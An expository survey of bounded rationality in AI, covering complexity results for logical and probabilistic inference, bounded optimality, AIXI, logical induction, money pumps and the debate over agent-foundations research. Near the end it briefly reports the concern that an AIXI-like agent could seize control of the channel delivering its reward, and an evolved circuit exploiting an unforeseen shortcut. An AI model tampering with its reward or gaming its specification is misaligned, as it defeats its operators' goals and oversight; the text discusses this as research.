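The norm "Do not believe a contradiction" seems easy to follow. Suppose a mechanic believes that the fault is in the pump or the valve, and that it is not in the pump. The simplest way to check whether these beliefs are consistent is to go through the four combinations of "in the pump" and "in the valve" being true or false. Both beliefs are true if the fault is in the valve and not in the pump, so they are consistent. If the mechanic also believes that the fault is not in the valve, no combination makes all three beliefs true.

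Each added proposition doubles the number of possible combinations of true and false. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out in 1986 that 140 logically independent beliefs give about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations. An ultra-fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to go through them all, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*. Even that would require checking more than 10^24 combinations a second.

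More efficient methods skip most of the combinations, but none is known to be fast on every set of beliefs. A method usually counts as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as *n*² (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computational Complexity Theory*). For *n* = 140, *n*² is 19,600, while 2^*n* is Cherniak's number, about 1.4 × 10^42.

Deciding whether a set of statements is consistent belongs to a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that deciding consistency is among the hardest problems in this class, or *NP-complete*. They showed how to describe any quick check, step by step, as a set of statements that is consistent exactly when some solution would pass. A fast method for deciding consistency would therefore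 solve every problem in NP quickly, including many in scheduling and logistics that people have worked on for decades. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists.

The other logical norm, accepting what follows from one's beliefs, is no easier. A conclusion follows exactly when the beliefs are inconsistent with its denial, so a program that could quickly check either consistency or what follows could also quickly check the other. Even a correct proof can be too long to write down. If eleven pigeons go into ten holes, two must obviously share a hole. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that in resolution, the system behind many automated theorem provers, the shortest proof of this principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Samuel Buss later found much shorter proofs in another standard system, so the length depends on the rules of inference as well as on the problem.

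The difficulty of checking consistency also depends on the language in which the beliefs are expressed. In first-order logic, which Pollock gave OSCAR, Church's theorem shows that no program can settle the question for every set of beliefs. Checking is quick if every belief is a simple fact, a denial of one, or a rule such as "if the pump is hot and the valve is shut, then the pressure is high". A program can apply the rules until they yield nothing new, then look for a contradiction. But this language can't express the mechanic's first belief, that the fault is in the pump *or* the valve.

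### Calculating probabilities

Replacing firm beliefs with probabilities makes the problem harder, if anything. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in belief networks is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is essentially because a network can represent a consistency problem.

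For the mechanic's beliefs, the network could begin with two fair coin tosses, one for "in the pump" and one for "in the valve". Each belief gets a variable that is true if the coins make the belief true, and false otherwise. Further variables combine the beliefs two at a time, and the last of these is true only if every belief is true. With the mechanic's first two beliefs, the last variable has a probability of .25, because one of the four combinations of tosses makes both beliefs true. Adding the third belief reduces the probability to 0, because no combination makes all three true. A program that could quickly calculate the probability in any network could therefore quickly check any set of beliefs for consistency. It could also count the combinations that make all the beliefs true, which seems to be harder than finding one.

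Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that finding a rough answer is also NP-hard if the program must guarantee that its error stays below some limit. This is true for any limit under .5. A limit just under .5 is an extremely weak guarantee, since a program that always answers .5 is never wrong by more than .5.

To see why, suppose a program could always give such rough answers quickly. We enter the mechanic's first two beliefs as true and ask for the probability that the fault is in the pump. The correct answer is 0, so the program's answer is below .5, and we settle on "not in the pump". We enter that as true too and ask for the probability that the fault is in the valve. The correct answer is now 1, so the program's answer is above .5, and we settle on "in the valve".

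In general, an answer above .5 guarantees that the proposition is true in at least one combination that works, and an answer below .5 that it is false in at least one. With 140 propositions, 140 rough answers produce a complete combination, and we only have to check whether it makes every belief true. If it doesn't, the beliefs were inconsistent. So even rough answers would let us solve every problem in NP. Dagum and Luby showed that random sampling doesn't avoid the difficulty either, unless another widely held conjecture is false.

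Yet Pathfinder ran on an ordinary computer. Its simple Bayes version needs at most 51 × 130 = 6,630 multiplications to weigh 130 findings for 51 diseases. Larger networks can be easy too, because the amount of computation depends more on how the variables are connected than on how many there are. For example, a program can work along a chain of 100 yes-or-no variables, each depending only on the one before, with about 400 multiplications, although the variables have about 10^30 combinations of values.

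*Treewidth* measures roughly how many variables a program has to consider together. It is 1 for the chain, but a program that has to consider 30 variables at once needs a table of about a billion entries. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) reports that the running time of the standard method grows exponentially with treewidth but only in proportion to the size of the network. Builders therefore try to limit the number of arrows that point to any one variable. The paper also proves that no method can be fast on arbitrary networks of large treewidth, assuming a conjecture somewhat stronger than the usual one. A method for a particular kind of network might still exploit some other feature.

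One such feature is the absence of extreme probabilities. The mechanic's network lacks this feature, because it depends on variables that are certain to be true or false. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, point out that their earlier result holds only for networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, and they found a fast approximation method for networks without such probabilities. A symptom that occurs in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones causes no trouble, because the ratio is only 8. A finding that never occurs in healthy people makes the ratio infinite. This restriction is awkward for a general agent, because much of what it knows consists of near-certain rules, such as that a switch turns on a light.

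### What a worst-case result shows

All these results concern the worst case, meaning the input of a given size on which a program takes longest. One difficult input of each size is enough to make a problem hard, even if a program solves all the others instantly. The results also describe how running time grows with the input size *n*, so we can infer little from them about the running time at any particular size. For example, a method that needs *n*^100 steps counts as fast, although it takes about 10^30 steps for *n* = 2, while one that needs 1.001^*n* steps counts as slow, although it takes fewer than three for *n* = 1,000.

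Engineers routinely use programs to check the consistency of circuit designs containing many thousands of propositions, far more than Cherniak's 140. This works because real designs have structure that lets a program rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. Cherniak's figure shows that checking every combination is impractical, but it doesn't show that 140 ordinary beliefs can't be checked for consistency in other ways.

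So if the usual conjectures are correct, no program can follow the norms of logic and probability in every case and always finish in reasonable time. A program can still follow them in most of the cases it is given. This helps Pollock less than it helps a circuit designer, because Pollock wanted an agent for all kinds of environments, and the designer of such an agent can't choose its problems in advance.

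Pollock had always denied that real agents must believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so he could say that these results support him. But his own theory is similarly hard to compute. If 40 pairs of witnesses contradict each other as Jones and Smith do, there are 2^40 (about a trillion) ways to mark their arguments. A program can take the shortcut of handling each pair separately only if the disputes are unrelated. OSCAR avoided the problem by acting on whatever conclusions it had reached so far, which raises the question of how long it should reason before acting.

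### Four definitions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that AI had been using the wrong definition of rationality. They compared four:

1. *Perfect rationality:* at every instant, the agent does whatever has the highest expected utility given what it has observed. No agent can achieve this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time.
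2. *Calculative rationality:* the agent eventually returns the choice that was right when it began to deliberate.
3. *Metalevel rationality:* for each decision, the agent finds the best combination of deliberation and action, counting the cost of the deliberation.
4. *Bounded optimality:* the agent runs the program that does best on its machine and in its environment.

In Russell and Subramanian's chess example, a calculatively rational program finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. If it had three minutes for the move, it would answer in about 6 × 10^44 years, long after it had lost on time. They call the behaviour of such programs "absurdly far from being rational". The program calculates the best move in the abstract game of chess, but its task is to win games against a clock.

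Russell and Subramanian also distinguished what is *computable* from what is *feasible*. A way of behaving is computable if some program eventually produces the right outputs, and feasible on a given machine if some program running on it produces them at the right times. Perfect chess is computable, but they argue that it isn't feasible.

Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman had suggested instead keeping the old standard and restricting agents to problems they can solve quickly. Russell and Subramanian note that Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued strongly against this. A restricted language like the one without "or" makes the agent faster but leaves it unable to describe some of the situations it may face.

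### Deciding when to stop thinking

The economist Herbert Simon had suggested a simpler rule, *satisficing*, in which an agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. For some problems, expected utility theory can determine the level. Suppose offers for a bicycle are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, and each new offer costs the seller $2 to find. The seller should accept the first offer of at least $80. With $80 in hand, another offer has a 20% chance of being higher, by $10 on average, so the expected gain from looking for it equals the $2 cost.

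The same reasoning applies to calculation. Suppose a firm is choosing between two suppliers. Supplier A would save it $10,000. Supplier B would save it either $4,000 or $14,000, with equal probability, and the firm could find out which by analysing data it already has. Without the analysis, it should choose A. With it, the firm will switch to B half the time and save an extra $4,000, so the analysis is worth $2,000 on average. If B would save either $8,500 or $9,500, the firm would still learn more about B from the analysis but would choose A either way, so the analysis would be worth nothing.

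The *value of computation* is how much a computation is expected to improve the decision, minus the loss from the time it takes. Doyle wanted reasoners to make this kind of estimate. A program that uses it practises *metareasoning*, or reasoning about its own reasoning.

But a program that evaluates computations one at a time can miss those that are worthwhile only together. Suppose B would save $9,000, plus or minus $800 for each of two independent uncertainties, and the firm can resolve each for $50. Resolving either one alone can raise the estimate for B to at most $9,800, which is too low to change the decision. Resolving both has a one in four chance of showing that B would save $10,600. That chance is worth $150 on average, and resolving both costs at most $100. A program that considers only the next step resolves neither uncertainty.

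A program could instead consider every possible sequence of calculations, but that also takes time. It would then have to work out whether considering them all is worth the time, whether working *that* out is worth the time, and so on. This is the regress in metalevel rationality. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best deliberation is often harder than solving the original problem. The statistician I. J. Good, who proposed this kind of rationality, described a nearly practical procedure for chess, but Russell and Subramanian judged it far from optimal.

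Designers stop the regress by choosing in advance a policy that takes little computation to follow. Many game programs search one move ahead, then two, then three, so that they have a move ready whenever time runs out. Doyle (1997) agreed in *Bounded Rationality* that metareasoning need not be viciously circular. But a policy that avoids the regress isn't necessarily a good one, and Russell and Subramanian saw no reason to think existing policies were optimal in any sense.

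### The best program for a machine

Their solution was to choose among programs instead of actions or deliberations. Let *M* be a machine and *E* a set of environments, each with a probability. V(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the average utility that program *l* achieves when it runs on *M* in these environments. The bounded-optimal program is:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on M

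In words, it is the program with the highest average score on that machine. The score already includes any loss from time spent computing, including time spent choosing what to compute, so the definition avoids the regress.

Such a program must exist. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold a finite number of different programs, 2^(2^26), and at least one of them does best at tournament chess. But that number has about 20 million digits, and the definition gives no method for finding the best program. Russell and Subramanian had not identified it, and they started with something much simpler.

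Their example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The next letter arrives at a random time, and the machine has to sort the current one by then. The machine can run several recognition procedures, and slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the best procedure that has finished.

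Suppose a quick procedure takes one second and reads 40% of letters correctly, while a slow one takes five seconds and reads 80%. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within ten seconds, and a letter is worth 1 if the machine sorts it correctly and 0 otherwise. The possible programs score as follows:

| Program | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | .9 × .4 | .36 |
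| Slow only | .5 × .8 | .40 |
| Quick, then slow | .5 × .4 + .4 × .8 | .52 |

Running both is best, because the quick answer is available during the five seconds in which the slow procedure is working.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter with 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds. The best list of networks to run in sequence must go from less to more accurate, which still leaves 2^40 possible lists, about a trillion. Their algorithm builds the best one from shorter lists in about 1.3 million steps. At the most productive speed, about six letters a minute, the best list scored about 7% higher than the best single network. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

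This is close to the clean test of improvement described at the start, since both programs use the same networks and the same machine. But it was a simulation that assumed a relation between time and accuracy, and an engineer might have thought of adding a quick procedure without any theory. The result also supports only the weak version of Pollock's claim, because the sorter runs through its list without calculating expected utilities, which the designer does instead.

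The designer also needs to know how good each procedure is, but a rough estimate is enough. Russell and Subramanian proved that if a learning method finds procedures within .03 of the best available and estimates their quality to within .01, the resulting program will very probably score within .03 + 2 × .01 = .05 of the optimum. They expected learning to play a large part in finding such programs.

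### A guarantee up to a constant factor

Strict bounded optimality is very demanding, since changing a single instruction could make some other program the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser version, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program *l* meets it if there is some fixed number *k* such that, in every sufficiently complex environment and for every rival program *l′*:

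V*(l, kM) ≥ V*(l′, M)

Here *kM* is a machine *k* times as fast as *M*, and V* is a program's score in the worst environment of a given complexity. They wrote that a program is "basically along the right lines" if it needs only a faster machine to match all competing programs.

With this definition, they could construct a program that works without knowing its deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, and keeps doubling, always saving the best answer so far. Suppose the deadline is five seconds. The programs for one, two, four and eight seconds together take 15 seconds, but a machine four times as fast finishes them in 3.75. The last program had the equivalent of eight seconds on the slower machine, so it does at least as well there as the best program for five seconds. A fourfold increase in speed is always enough if the separate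 programs are optimal, because the runs up to the first one that is at least as long as the deadline add up to less than four times the deadline.

Programs that are only asymptotically optimal need a larger increase in speed. The factor, *k*, could be a million and still satisfy the definition, which is why Russell and Subramanian said they would be happy with such a program unless *k* were enormous. Even a factor of four is large in practice, where a 7% gain from the same hardware is worth having. The guarantee is more useful for showing that a design isn't fundamentally wrong than for choosing between two reasonable ones.

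### Did an impossible standard hold AI back?

Pollock thought AI had no explicit theory of rationality. Russell and Subramanian thought it had one, which they traced to McCarthy's 1958 paper and to Newell, but that its requirements were impossible to meet. Programs that followed the theory ran far too slowly, so builders often ignored it and fell back on trial and error. In both accounts, builders end up relying on intuition, but the two accounts imply different remedies.

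The new diagnosis fits chess better than Pollock's does, because the theory of the best move was complete but too slow to run. It also explains why most of the field paid so little attention to McCarthy's theory. And it allows that a project could have failed with the right norms of reasoning because they took too long to apply.

Chess is evidence against Russell and Subramanian's suspicion, which they called "unproven", that a program designed for unlimited time is a poor starting point for one that has to act quickly. Deep Blue's builders started with the theory for unlimited time and cut the search short. Belief networks developed in a similar way, from exact methods to approximations. A standard that is impossible to meet also doesn't explain the Yale shooting problem, because time wasn't short there.

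Russell and Subramanian, like Doyle, argued mainly from principle rather than from the record of particular projects. They made a good case that perfect rationality was the wrong target for people building AI systems, but not that aiming at it was what delayed the field.

### Does the idea guide design?

Bounded optimality automatically passes Pollock's test for a theory of rationality, since it recommends only programs that the machine can run. It may look empty, because telling a chess programmer to write the best program for the machine gives little guidance. It also merely moves the regress to the designer, who must decide how long to search for a better program.

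The economist's version of bounded rationality faced a similar worry about vagueness. Doyle thought a single "right" theory was unlikely, because there are so many ways to weaken the ideal. He also noted a family of impossibility theorems that apply because practical agents assemble their preferences from many separate rules, much as an election combines the preferences of many voters. By analogy with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, any automatic method for resolving conflicts between the rules can be expected to work badly in some situations. Under bounded optimality, the designer doesn't have to choose between the weakened ideals, because only results count, but still has to specify the utilities by which to judge those results.

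Russell defended bounded optimality again in *Rationality and Intelligence* (2016), an update of a 1997 paper, arguing that it is closer to our informal notion of intelligence and narrows the gap between theory and practice. His more recent results, with Nick Hay, came from work on choosing which computations to run. This choice matters in game programs that decide on a move by simulating many possible continuations. A simulated loss uses only computing time, so the program can explore a bad-looking move that it would never play. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recommended starting with very restricted machines and environments, as in the mail sorter example, and solving the problem exactly for those.

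Psychologists have used the idea too. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a general method in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). A researcher works out which mental shortcut would make the best use of a person's limited time and computing power, then compares it with what people do. A habit that falls short of perfect rationality may turn out to be a sensible way to save effort. An essay on Edge gives the example of someone deciding whether to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where even a good decision is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

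If researchers using this method choose the limits after seeing the behaviour, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so they need independent evidence of the limits. The method also doesn't show that people calculate the value of their own thinking. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) stressed that theorists use optimisation as a tool, and that the theory doesn't claim the agent optimises. A designer can likewise use optimisation to design a system that need not perform it.

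The question has become practical with language models that write out their reasoning before answering, because developers must decide how much reasoning to pay for. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly after reasoning that costs 0.1 cents per question, and 84% after reasoning that costs ten times as much. The longer reasoning costs an extra 0.9 cents. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents, the average gain is only 0.4 cents, so the longer reasoning isn't worthwhile, but if a correct answer is worth a dollar, the average gain is 4 cents and it is worthwhile. These are averages across questions, and the extra reasoning is wasted on those the model would have answered correctly without it.

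A developer could have the model estimate the value of further thought as it goes along, which is called metareasoning, but the estimates also take compute. Or the developer could train the model with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for length, so that it learns when to stop. The second approach is a search for a bounded-optimal program, although training isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The definition of bounded optimality implies that the score should account for the compute used in thinking, but it doesn't help with the search, which is most of the work.

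## Theories of ideal agents and the dispute over their use

Researchers who study bounded optimality start with a particular machine and ask which program would do best on it. Others define ideal reasoning first and then ask how a real machine could come close to it. Under Pollock's test, such a definition is wrong if nobody can build an agent on it. Defenders of theories of ideal reasoning treat them as standards instead, and some have argued that the builders of advanced AI will need such standards to know whether their systems are safe.

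### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known ideal agent, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its aim is to collect as much reward as it can. It assumes only that some computer program, which it doesn't know, produces the observations and rewards. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its choice of action at time *t* in a formula that we can split into two lines:

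a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} (r_t + … + r_{t+m}) × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q that output o_1 r_1 … o_{t+m} r_{t+m} when given a_1 … a_{t+m}

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *m* is the number of further steps the agent looks ahead, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of program *q* in bits. AIXI considers every possible future over those steps and weights each one by the programs that would produce both the past and that future. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose well at every later step. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI gives simple explanations more weight without excluding complicated ones.

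Suppose AIXI has one step left and can press a left or a right button. Only two programs fit its observations so far. Under a 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under a 13-bit program, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 10. The shorter program gets 2^3 = 8 times the weight, so its probability is 8/9. The expected reward is 8/9 for pressing left and 10/9 for pressing right, so AIXI presses right, although it assigns a probability of 8/9 to getting nothing.

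AIXI learns quickly in the sense that its total prediction error stays limited however long it runs. If the shortest description of its environment takes 1,000 bits, the squared errors in its predicted probabilities add up to no more than about 693 on average (1,000 times the natural logarithm of 2). After enough steps, nearly all its predictions must therefore be nearly right.

But no computer can run AIXI. Infinitely many programs fit any history, and no general method can determine whether a given program will ever produce the required output. Even with a perfect model of the environment, planning would run into Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, because AIXI would have to consider every possible action, observation and reward. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs shorter than *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. A computer could run this version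 in principle, but for *l* = 100 there are about 10^30 programs to try.

Veness and colleagues built a much smaller approximation. It considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs, and again gives simpler models more weight. It samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures instead of examining every one, and concentrates on the promising ones.

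One of their test problems has a tiger behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the gold, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening, which gives the tiger's true position 85% of the time. Opening a door at once is worth −45 on average, and opening one after a single report is worth −6.5. Once one door has two more tiger reports than the other, opening the door with fewer reports is worth about 6.7, so the agent should listen until then. That rule earns about 1.1 per cycle in the long run. The program averaged 1.12, although it started with no information about how the problem worked.

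It came close to the best possible score on all eight small problems, which included a simplified form of poker, and did at least as well as two other learning programs. But it was slow. The tiger problem took 25,000 cycles of experience and more than ten seconds of search per decision. Noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random took 500,000 cycles.

Veness and colleagues also tested the planner by replacing it with a simpler one that compares only the next action and assumes random moves after that. They kept the learned model and the number of simulated futures the same. On six of the eight problems, the scores were nearly equal. On a harder tiger problem, in which the agent has to listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door, the full planner averaged 3.97 per cycle and the simple one −0.97. This is good evidence that explicitly calculating expected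 reward can improve a system, at least when a good result takes several coordinated steps.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the program could not see the whole maze. It learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect the same program to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it try random actions while learning, because using Bayesian methods to decide when to explore took too much computation.

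### The choice of prior

In AIXI, a program's length determines how plausible it is, but that length depends on the programming language, so the programmer's intuitions can still enter through the choice of language. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can have an enormous effect on an agent that acts.

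They constructed a "dogmatic" prior, a set of starting probabilities that makes AIXI follow almost any policy the designer likes. The prior assigns a high probability to a world that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once AIXI departs from it. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts only every third bit correctly. With one choice of prior, AIXI is 91% sure that departing from the policy would mean zero reward forever. It therefore expects at most .09 per bit from departing, even if it would otherwise predict perfectly, and about .33 from following the policy. So AIXI keeps to the policy, although tossing a coin would get .5 on average. It never learns that departing would not end its rewards, because the real world and the one it expects look identical as long as it follows the policy.

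Allowing only languages that translate easily into an ordinary one would not always exclude such priors. In this example, ordinary programs need only about four extra bits to run in the dogmatic language, and if the policy is simple, the translation in the other direction is short too. Leike and Hutter add that this restriction only shifts the problem to choosing the ordinary language.

Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses, but the new results undermined these claims to optimality. One such sense was *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, even one that does nothing, because for any policy there is some environment that rewards it and punishes the others. They concluded that AIXI is only a "relative theory", dependent on the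 choice of language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI from taking any action.

Tor Lattimore designed an agent whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever its prior, provided it explores enough. But exploring enough sometimes requires the agent to take actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous.

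Although no sensible designer would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, the result shows that the formula doesn't guarantee good behaviour by itself. Someone still has to judge which prior is reasonable, and that judgment relies on the kind of intuition that Pollock wanted a theory to replace.

### Agents inside their environment

AIXI is also separate from the world it reasons about. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can alter how it chooses. A real program, however, runs on hardware that it could damage or that someone could switch off.

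AIXI has a related difficulty with other agents. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, but no computer can simulate AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore doesn't consider any world that contains a second AIXI. Its guarantee of learning quickly doesn't cover such worlds.

Both works look for a version of the theory without this separation. The simplest change is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations. If it has always seen a copy of itself act as it does, it can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this version fails. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* proves some results in its favour and some against it. These theoretical advances don't make AIXI any easier to run.

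### Logical induction

AIXI has unlimited time for deduction, so it is never unsure what follows from what it knows, as real reasoners often are. For example, few people know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked what degree of belief would be reasonable before anyone has done the calculation. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

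"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Each day, a theorem prover adds to its list of proved sentences, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is any trading strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time.

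If the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day and, once the theorem prover has proved the sentence, gain 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If it is provable that at least one of two sentences is true, but not which one, a trader can buy ten shares in one at 20 cents each and ten in the other at 30 cents each. The 20 shares cost $5 and are together worth at least $10.

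A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this criterion. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, gives each one a budget, and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. Each day it searches for prices that limit the combined trader's possible gain to at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, for a total of less than a dollar. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no trader can.

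Such prices exist even for a sentence like "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents", which is true and a bargain below 50 cents, but false and overpriced at 50 cents or more. They exist because the definition requires a trader's orders to change gradually with the price, so a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

Many other properties follow from the criterion. For example, prices must eventually settle. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices obey the laws of probability. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large *n*, long before the theorem prover reaches that digit.

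*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, describes the criterion as "feasible", but in Russell and Subramanian's terms it is only computable. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about, the ability Doyle had found missing from logic.

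The guarantees also apply only in the long run. If someone replaced the prices on the first billion days with arbitrary numbers, the market would still meet the criterion. No program can calculate, for every theorem and every level of confidence, the day after which the price will stay above that level. Anyone with such a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable, which Church's theorem rules out. The theory shows that a computer can manage logical uncertainty in a principled way, but it gives a user no reason to trust the price on any given day.

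### Can others exploit an incoherent agent?

The criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book argument, which Hitchcock used against Pollock's treatment of belief. A similar argument, the money pump, supports the norms for preferences.

A hypothetical collector prefers a Monet print to a Degas, a Degas to a Renoir, and a Renoir to a Monet, each by enough to pay $10 to trade up. The collector starts with the Monet. A dealer offers the Renoir for the Monet and $10, then the Degas for the Renoir and $10, and finally the Monet for the Degas and $10. The collector accepts every offer and ends up with the same Monet and $30 less. Ten rounds would cost $300. No utilities fit these preferences, because the Monet would need a higher utility than the Degas, the Degas a higher one than the Renoir, and the Renoir a higher one than the Monet.

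The pump works only if the collector takes each offer without thinking ahead. A collector who knows about all three offers will see that accepting the second leads to accepting the third, and so to owning the Monet again. Since the collector prefers the Renoir, they should accept the first offer and then stop. That costs $10 and leaves them with a print worth at least $10 more to them. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump that also works on people who think ahead, but it needs a dealer who keeps making offers after a refusal.

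Logical induction depends on the similar assumption that the reasoner must buy and sell in a market at the prices it lists, whereas most people with inconsistent beliefs can decline to bet.

Another reply concerns completeness, the condition that an agent can rank any two alternatives. Suppose a traveller has a ticket to Oslo with $100 of spending money and can't say whether she would rather have a ticket to Rome. She isn't indifferent, because she still couldn't say if the $100 were removed. She might accept a swap to Rome, and later a swap from Rome to Oslo without the money. She would then have lost $100 without acting against any preference.

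She can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option she has already given up. Once she has given up Oslo with $100, she refuses Oslo without it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that this rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from such pumps, so the threat of exploitation doesn't show that capable agents must maximise expected utility. A defender of the norm could answer that once the traveller has chosen Rome, she behaves as if she ranked it at least as high as Oslo with $100. She does, but her preferences didn't determine that ranking beforehand, so nobody could have used it to predict her choice.

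Money pumps are a practical danger for a system that automatically accepts any trade it slightly prefers and deals with people who want its money. An automated purchasing agent may be in that position, but a theorem prover isn't. Researchers can separately measure how often current language models have inconsistent preferences.

### The case for theory first

Even if these norms are the right ideal, builders of AI may not need them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the best-known case that builders do need them, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted advanced systems to pursue their operators' goals reliably, including in situations no programmer had foreseen, and thought testing alone could not show that a system would do so.

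One of Soares and Fallenstein's examples is an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits to find one that would produce a regular signal. The circuit it found used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. They feared that more intelligent systems would find shortcuts that were much harder to foresee, so they wanted a formal account of what problem a system is meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it.

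Soares and Fallenstein's main analogy is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person inside. He reasoned that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves and replies, giving programmers an ideal for their shortcuts to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to describe such an ideal for intelligence in general.

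The analogy fits AIXI well, which gave Veness and colleagues an ideal to approximate. It is weaker for agents in the real world, because chess has fixed rules and a definition of winning, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that researchers still had to work out the equivalents for such agents. For instance, they pointed out that an agent like AIXI might do best by seizing control of the channel that delivers its reward. To avoid this, a designer has to score what happens in the world instead of what the agent perceives, and nobody knew how to do that for goals such as human flourishing.

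Their claim also differs from Pollock's. They accepted that people might build extremely capable systems with poorly understood methods, and argued only that nobody could then make those systems safe. A successful system built without theory would therefore refute Pollock's diagnosis but not their argument.

### The critics

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, estimated about a 10% chance that a mature version of MIRI's programme would significantly help researchers to build safe AI. He started from about 20% and halved it because other methods, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, looked more promising and might leave little for the theory to add.

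Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, but he doubted that better ones would describe the systems people build. He had found no case in which a complete axiomatic theory of an AI system had helped anyone design it or fix its faults. He also noted that the work had little support among AI researchers, including the academics his organisation had asked to review five of the papers, although two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He still favoured funding some of the research, because few others would pay for it and he might be wrong.

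Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and that Bayes, Turing and Shannon were better examples of useful theory. The medical programs are evidence for his second claim, since Heckerman used probability theory to explain what MYCIN's certainty factors meant and where they went wrong. But probability theory covers only part of what an agent does, so it isn't the complete theory that Dewey was looking for.

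In 2018 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether a simple theory of rationality exists. He contrasted momentum in physics, which has an exact definition and obeys simple laws, with fitness in biology, which is a useful idea but depends on many details of organisms and their surroundings. He suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. If so, a one-line theory such as AIXI will leave out most of what makes an agent capable.

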